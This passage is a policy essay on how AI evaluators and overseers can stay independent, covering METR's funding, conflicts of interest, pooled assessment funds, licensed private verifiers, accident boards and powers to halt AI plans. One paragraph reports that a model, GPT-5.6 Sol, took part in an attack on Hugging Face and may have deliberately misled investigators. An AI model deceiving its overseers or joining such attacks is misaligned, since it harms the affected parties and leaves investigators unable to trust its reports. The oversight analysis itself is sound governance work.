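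Rotating examiners helps, but each new examiner has to learn the company, and METR's team of six has few people to rotate. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. A similar rule would be harder on AI evaluators, because there are only a few frontier developers and the best-paid jobs there are the obvious next step in an evaluator's career.

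### Who pays METR

METR "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, which protects it from the rating agencies' problem. It says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

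Epoch AI, an independent group that studies AI trends and builds tests for models, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has paid relationships with large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. Those relationships may be harmless when it researches chips or data centres, but they would be awkward if it had to judge whether Google's safeguards work.

METR has become stricter about donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated forum post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) that METR was open to donations from individual employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if these donations made up less than half its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

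It still accepts free access to the companies' models, which it needs for its tests. For example, when investigators examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, they used free credits from OpenAI to run GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

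Free credits give an AI company some leverage over an evaluator such as METR, even though they aren't income, because an evaluator who has planned a study around them can't finish it if the company takes them away. A public overseer could avoid this by paying the normal price.

### Shares, friends and former employers

Critics have also looked for conflicts of interest among METR's donors. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that METR ultimately depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose family has put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* calculates that the stake could be worth more than $7 billion, but does not check the allegation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's page lists only some of its donors, and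 neither of the two funders in Bass's account is among them.

Even if the money did reach METR, it isn't obvious which way it would bias METR's assessments. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares gains from good news about the company, but a donor who funds safety research because they fear AI may prefer bad news. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) describes METR's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying AI risks, and names the Trump adviser David Sacks among those who have commented on METR's ties to the AI world. METR's policy is to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it cannot remove. METR could answer much of the criticism by also publishing every large donor's holdings in AI companies.

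Moves from AI companies to oversight bodies raise similar doubts. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*). More recently, Joe Benton moved to METR from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.

Former employees of AI companies know where a company keeps records that could embarrass it, and a ban on hiring them would leave evaluators short of expertise. But they may be less independent if they have friends on the team under review or still own shares, which staff often can't sell for some time. An overseer could require new staff to sell their shares when they can, and keep them off cases involving a former employer until they have.

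### What more than 100 researchers asked for

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms such evaluators should insist on. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would get some of the work, so they have a professional interest as well as relevant experience.

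The letter sets five conditions, paraphrased here:

- Evaluators should control their reports. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Each company should take in several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should get only limited time to request narrow cuts.
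- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators should be confident of their funding even after a critical report.
- Evaluators should have the access that senior employees doing similar work have, including private conversations with staff.

The ban on other business is sensible. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

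The rule on payment is weaker than it looks, because it would allow a company to pay a flat fee and hire someone else the next year, as Gujarat's plants could. Even a flat fee can depend on the findings if the company decides who gets the next one. The secure funding promised in the fourth condition would help, but the letter doesn't specify who should provide the money.

The fourth condition also protects the evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account.

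### A fund between the company and its assessor

A pooled fund would separate a company's payment from its choice of assessor. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies each contribute 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels they cite. A developer that invested $200 billion would owe $100 million, more than METR raised in its record six months.

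The fund would both choose and pay the assessors, which combines the first two changes in Gujarat. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

A weakness of the proposal is that companies would set up the fund themselves, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. A company that repeatedly disliked the reports could stop paying, and the others might not want to cover its share. A legislature could solve this problem by making the payment a compulsory levy, but that would involve the government in the funding.

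Koivula and Tlaie cite a historical precedent for companies organising their own inspections. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers, which became the first of the safety organisations known as TÜV. But the association also insured the boilers, so it would lose money if its inspectors missed a crack. No insurer could pay for a permanent loss of human control over AI, and nobody could claim in time if it happened in 2060.

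### Should companies choose among private verifiers?

Some people want companies to keep choosing their own verifiers, because competition might produce better tests. Gillian Hadfield, the AI governance researcher who advised on California's November report, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this in 2023. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has a similar plan. Under both plans, the government sets the safety results it wants and licenses private organisations to check for them. A verifier whose clients fell short of those results could lose its licence.

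In Fathom's plan, developers join voluntarily and get partial protection from lawsuits in return. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. The plan is attractive because governments struggle to hire machine-learning experts, whereas a verifier that pays market salaries could recruit them. A verifier that invented a faster or more revealing test would also win clients.

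Scholl thinks developers would instead pick whichever verifier did the minimum required for its license fastest and most cheaply. He notes that the government had approved the rating agencies too. He also doubts that anyone can insulate facts from politics, since people still fight over vaccines even though they are safe. He points out that under Hadfield and Clark's plan, but not Fathom's, the private regulator could impose real penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client.

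Reputation was too weak to stop the false readings in Gujarat, though supporters could argue that it does restrain verifiers. Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron, and there was some evidence that Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But Gujarat already had private auditors, official certificates and the threat of losing them, much like the licences in these plans, and competition there pushed prices below the cost of doing the work.

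Scholl is therefore probably right that licensing alone won't be enough. But the same trial is evidence against giving up on private verifiers, because the auditors who became more honest were private firms, and some of them were still filing flattering reports elsewhere.

He also notes a drawback of random assignment: verifiers who can't compete for clients have less reason to improve their tests. Bonuses might help, as in Gujarat, where auditors could earn more by being accurate. AI verifiers could compete for bonuses by, for example, finding faults that a referee had planted in a test system. This would reward skill at finding today's faults but would help little with claims about later generations. The licensing plans have the same problem, because a government can't withdraw a licence now over results that won't arrive until 2060.

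### Ministers who want the industry to grow

Public funding would free an overseer from relying on the companies' money, but governments also want AI companies to succeed. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Japan's nuclear safety agency was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima disaster happened. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and Japan moved safety regulation to a new agency.

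Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the department responsible for growing the country's AI industry. Ministers don't necessarily interfere with its tests, and being close to government helps it get attention. But if the institute found that a developer planning a large investment in Britain was losing track of its own research, the same minister would have to welcome both the investment and the finding. In the United States, President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

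A government can also weaken an office by cutting its budget, without changing the law. In 2014 Australia's government announced that it would abolish the national information commissioner's office, which handled freedom-of-information disputes. The bill stalled in the Senate, but the government had already cut the office's funding. The office in Canberra closed, and the commissioner, John McMillan, worked from home. The government said the plan would save money. Its motive is hard to prove, which is partly why budget cuts are a convenient form of retaliation.

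A legislature can also end a body's work by cutting its funding. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied the effects of new technologies, and its doubts about missile defence had annoyed some Republicans. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it, mainly on grounds of cost. The law that created the office is still in force, but the office has had no staff since.

An overseer for later generations would be especially vulnerable to budget cuts, since the people it serves can't protest them. A levy on developers would help if the law fixed the rate and sent the money directly to the office. Parliament could also set the budget for five years at a time, so that a cut couldn't immediately follow an unwelcome report. Neither protection is complete, because Parliament can usually repeal such a law with the same size of majority it needed to pass it.

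### Long terms and shared appointments

Britain's chief public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has unusually strong protection. The prime minister proposes a candidate but needs the agreement of the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, who by convention belongs to the opposition. The auditor serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses can end it early. A parliamentary commission, rather than the Treasury, reviews the office's budget.

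The single term matters because an official who hopes for a second one has a reason to please whoever grants it. New Zealand's environment commissioner serves renewable five-year terms and has still published unwelcome reports, so renewal doesn't always do harm. An official limited to one term still has a reason to please a future employer, which for an AI commissioner might be a developer. The law could combine the single term with a good pension and a few years' ban on working for the companies the commissioner investigated.

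Ten-year terms could also keep a bad commissioner, or a good one whose technical knowledge has become outdated, in office for years. Replacing one of five commissioners every two years would preserve the long terms while regularly bringing in someone with recent experience. It would also prevent one government from choosing all five, unless it stayed in power for most of a decade.

Appointment by parliament protects an office only while decisions about it need the support of several parties. Hungary required a two-thirds vote of parliament to remove its commissioner for future generations, but a government with a two-thirds majority could rewrite the constitution and merge the office into another. Requiring the opposition to agree to appointments, as Britain does, wouldn't have prevented the merger, though it would have made it harder to install a loyal replacement.

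In the United States, independence from the president would also limit what the office could do. The president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, who serves a single 15-year term. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that because Congress could remove this official, it could not give the official the executive power to carry out budget cuts. An AI commissioner who answered to Congress would probably face the same limit if the job included stopping a model. A commissioner who only investigated, reported and recommended would be much easier to protect from the White House.

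## What happens after a critical finding

Suppose an AI commissioner reports that researchers at the hypothetical company can explain only four of ten experiments that reviewers picked at random. The managers might hire more people to follow the models' work, or they might change nothing. A commissioner who can only investigate, report and recommend can't force them to act on the finding.

### From a quiet word to a halt

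Six things can follow a critical finding. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Consequence | Why the company might change course | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Managers can fix the problem without embarrassment | They don't want to, and nobody else knows |
| Publication | Customers, investors, staff and legislators can react | Few of them understand the finding or care about it |
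| Duty to respond | Managers have to defend a refusal in writing | Any reason will do |
| Escalation to the board | Directors can overrule managers | Directors rely on the managers or want the same thing |
| Referral to a regulator | An official with legal powers takes over | No rule covers the plan, or the regulator won't act |
| Suspension | The plan stops whether or not the company agrees | Officials hesitate, or a court lifts the order |

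Private advice can work well. The managers may not know that their staff have lost track of the research, and they can admit it more easily if nobody has accused them in public. If they already know and don't mind, the commissioner needs a stronger measure than private advice.

The power to take stronger steps also makes weaker ones more effective. *Who Can Say No?* points out that bank supervisors send letters far more often than they withdraw licences, but a warning has little force if the bank knows that an order will never follow.

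Officials often hesitate to use their strongest powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. American nuclear regulators also hesitated over Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where acid was eating through the reactor's lid. In late 2001 they drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until mid-February. Workers found a hole in the lid in March. The regulator's inspector general later concluded that officials had allowed the delay largely to save the plant's owner money.

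### How often air crash investigators get their way

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Federal law gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing, but companies don't have to answer.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It usually reports that recipients act favourably on just over 80% of them. The yearly figures in its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% for two decades, so they are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. In 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, a success rate of 88%.

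The success rate looks lower if it includes open recommendations. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) tracked all 187 aviation recommendations the board made from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025, the board had closed 80 as acceptable, 29 as unacceptable and nine for other reasons, and 69 were still open. So recipients had satisfactorily completed only 43% of the recommendations at least five years after the board made them. The closed ones had taken an average of 1,381 days, or nearly four years, and that average will rise as the board closes the rest.

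Recipients can act much faster when the change is simple and the danger is obvious. In 2018 the board urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people couldn't quickly release, and the FAA did so three days later. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, the manufacturer changed its manual so that mechanics replace a small locking ring every time they take apart or repair the mechanism it secures.

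An overseer of long-term AI risk would more often recommend changes to how a company makes decisions. Roggow noticed that recommendations about management or regulation were more common among those with unacceptable responses than among those with acceptable ones. He didn't test the difference statistically, so it only hints that the overseer's recommendations might get unacceptable responses more often.

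### A warning from 2008

Aircraft in busy American airspace generally have to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out. Pilots with a receiver, ADS-B In, can see nearby traffic and get an alert if a collision is possible. In 2008, while the FAA was writing its rule on the broadcasts, the NTSB asked it to require the receivers too, but the FAA required only the broadcasts.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told senators that receivers would have alerted the helicopter's pilots 48 seconds before the collision and given the jet's pilots 59 seconds of warning instead of 19.5. She was defending her own agency's recommendation, but the main pilots' union also thinks the technology could have given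 more warning.

According to The Air Current, the FAA had repeatedly rejected the board's recommendation in formal letters, so a duty to respond made little difference. After the collision, the FAA wrote that it would start work on a rule.

AVweb's *NTSB* reports that some members of Congress objected to the cost in February 2026, and that another opponent, House transport committee chair Sam Graves, called ADS-B "an emerging technology". A bill requiring ADS-B receivers failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed that week.

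In November, Graves and three other committee leaders announced an agreement in principle to require them. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the negotiators had not settled the rules for military aircraft and that Congress had not yet passed the law. Families of the victims went to the Capitol that day to press for it.

It therefore took almost 17 years and 67 deaths to persuade enough people, and then another 22 months to reach an outline of a law. An AI overseer warning of harm to people in 2060 would have to persuade people without an accident to point to or victims' relatives coming to the Capitol.

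### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board does similar work after chemical accidents. Congress created it in 1990, and it started operating in 1998. It has made roughly a thousand recommendations and closed more than four-fifths of them, mostly because the recipients did what it asked or something close. This record is similar to the NTSB's and has the same weakness, because each board decides for itself what counts as success.

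The board's best-known unmet recommendation is for a general federal rule to prevent dust explosions in workplaces. Fine particles of sugar, flour, plastic or metal can explode if they hang in the air near a spark. In 2006 the board identified 281 dust fires and explosions over 25 years, which had killed 119 people, and recommended that the federal workplace-safety agency write the rule. Two years later sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The agency began work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it from its agenda in 2017.

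The dust study is closer to an AI overseer's work than most crash reports are, because it warned about a pattern that many companies shared. But the board could base its warning on 281 past accidents, while an overseer assessing long-term AI risks may have to warn developers before any accident has happened.

The board's lack of enforcement power has not protected it from attempts to close it. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed abolishing it, but Congress kept funding it. From 2020 it had only one member for more than a year. In 2025 the White House proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work and recommended policies it had no authority to enforce.

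An overseer of long-term risk can use near misses to partly make up for the lack of an accident. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but it helped prompt California to rethink its safety rules. A gradual handover of research to AI models might never produce such an incident. The overseer would then need a failed test that anyone could understand, such as a company's failure to run its own research for two weeks with its models switched off.

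### Could Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee act?

A finding could go to people above the managers instead of to the public. At Anthropic, these people include the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust exists to help Anthropic balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, so its mandate comes unusually close to covering people not yet born.

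The trust holds special shares that let it choose a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The trustees have come mainly from global health, AI safety and national security. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Two of the first five left within a year.

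The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop training a model. They would have to persuade the directors, or choose different ones when seats became available. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust is not known to have reversed a decision about a model, although a director it chose may have changed one in a private meeting.

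OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, because it can delay a model's release until the company deals with safety concerns. Sam Altman sat on the original committee in 2024 but left when OpenAI reorganised it that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members then were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora.

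In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee ordered a delay unless someone discloses who did. Power over releases also wouldn't cover the invented company's plan, which doesn't involve a release.

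A board can have the legal authority to make a decision and still be forced to reverse it, as OpenAI's was in November 2023. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A director who received a commissioner's report today would probably remember this.

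### Auditors who work for the board

Directors are also more likely to act on a finding if someone they trust has checked it. Many banks and listed companies have internal auditors, employees who examine the company's controls and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI developers could do the same. Companies that sign the European code of practice for general-purpose AI are already expected to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risks properly.

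Gomez and colleagues compare audits of three things:

- **Models.** Auditors check whether dangerous-capability tests and safeguards work. These audits are expensive and go out of date quickly.
- **Surrounding systems.** They check access controls, monitoring and responses to incidents.
- **Governance.** They check who can approve a risky step, whether warnings reach the board and whether anyone can override a safeguard. These audits cost the least and stay useful for longest.

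Governance audits suit long-term risk best. After the commissioner's report, an internal auditor at the hypothetical company could check whether the directors had read it, what they had told the managers to do, and whether anyone had done it by the deadline. An outsider who visits once a year would struggle to track a recommendation that closely.

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their jobs, and the board approves their work plan. If the founder dominates the board, reporting to it may not give auditors much independence. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an in-house chief auditor could bring in outside specialists, which would add expertise and some credibility. A law could also require the company to tell the commissioner whenever it dismisses its chief auditor, and to explain why.

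### A foundation with nothing but publicity

The private foundation proposed in *Who Can Say No?* could only publish its judgements of companies' answers about who controls their AI. It would keep a public list of companies that had not properly answered, including those that gave vague answers and those that gave none.

The proposal includes several protections against pressure. The foundation would have five to seven members, none of them from a company or investment fund under review. They would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its funding. Each company would see the foundation's judgement of it before publication, and the foundation would publish the company's unedited reply alongside.

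One model for this is Sweden's Council on Legislation, in which senior judges give a public opinion on a bill before parliament votes. They can't block the bill, but a government that goes ahead despite their objections has to do so openly. The comparison is a little generous to the foundation, since Swedish ministers face an opposition and voters, while an AI company could decide that few people read the list.

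The proposal relies on customers and investors to put pressure on a developer after a critical finding is published. A hospital might refuse to buy from a developer that can't name who can stop its system, and a pension fund might ask whether it has priced the risk. This pressure could work for failures that would harm the hospital's patients or the fund's returns. It is less likely to protect people in 2060, who aren't customers or shareholders today.

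A company could also pass the test without being safe. The invented company could meet every requirement by naming its head of research as the person who can stop the models, giving the date of her appointment, reporting that she had reviewed 12,000 experiments and changed none, and showing that the off switch had worked in a drill. *Who Can Say No?* treats the number of decisions changed after a challenge as more revealing than the number of stops, so a careful reader might question why she changed none. But the foundation would publish no ratings, and without access to the company's files, it couldn't discover that nobody reads the weekly summary.

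The foundation would at least be cheap to try. It would close after two years if no company or fund took part, and would say so publicly. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

### Should the overseer be able to stop a plan?

*Who Can Say No?* proposes the foundation as a first step. At a later stage, supervisors inside developers would have the power to halt large training runs, releases, or agents operating outside a test environment. Companies would first agree to this by contract, but the paper acknowledges that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A developer that could lose years of work if it were stopped might withdraw, so the paper predicts that lasting supervision will need a law.

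The main argument for a power to stop is that a commissioner who recommends against an irreversible handover may not get another chance if the recommendation isn't followed.

The power to stop plans also makes mistakes much more harmful. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 plans would lead to disaster, and that the commissioner catches nine of them but also wrongly objects to one in ten of the safe plans. The commissioner would then object to 108 plans, 99 of them safe. If the commissioner could only publish critical reports, the companies could argue back, but a commissioner with the power to stop plans would halt all 108.

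Those halts would still be worthwhile if preventing one disaster were worth more than 12 times the cost of an average halt, as preventing a permanent loss of control over AI surely would be. But nobody would see the nine prevented disasters, and 99 companies would have losses to show a judge or legislator.

Developers would certainly challenge an order to stop in court. California's proposed emergency shutdown power covers only urgent dangers, and even then a developer could seek an injunction. A commissioner who stopped the hypothetical company's plan would have to defend an estimate about 2060 against the company's experts, and an early defeat could make the office reluctant to intervene for years.

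Investigations might suffer too if a commissioner's findings could halt a company's main project, because lawyers would attend every interview and engineers would speak less freely. By contrast, people who sue for damages after a crash can't use the NTSB's final report as evidence, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate.

An office that can halt or delay what it oversees may also be abolished sooner, though the evidence is mixed. Israel's commission for future generations could delay bills and lasted one term. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been able to close power stations since 1975 and still exists. Nuclear companies need its licences to operate, and the public would probably not trust an unlicensed plant, so the industry has reasons to keep its regulator. AI developers don't depend on a commissioner in that way.

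A narrower power could keep much of the benefit. The commissioner could order a 30-day hold on a step that the company had not shown it could reverse, and only a regulator or court could extend the hold. The company's board would have to answer the finding in writing within those 30 days. The invented company's models could keep doing all their existing work, so a mistaken hold would do little more than delay the handover by a month.
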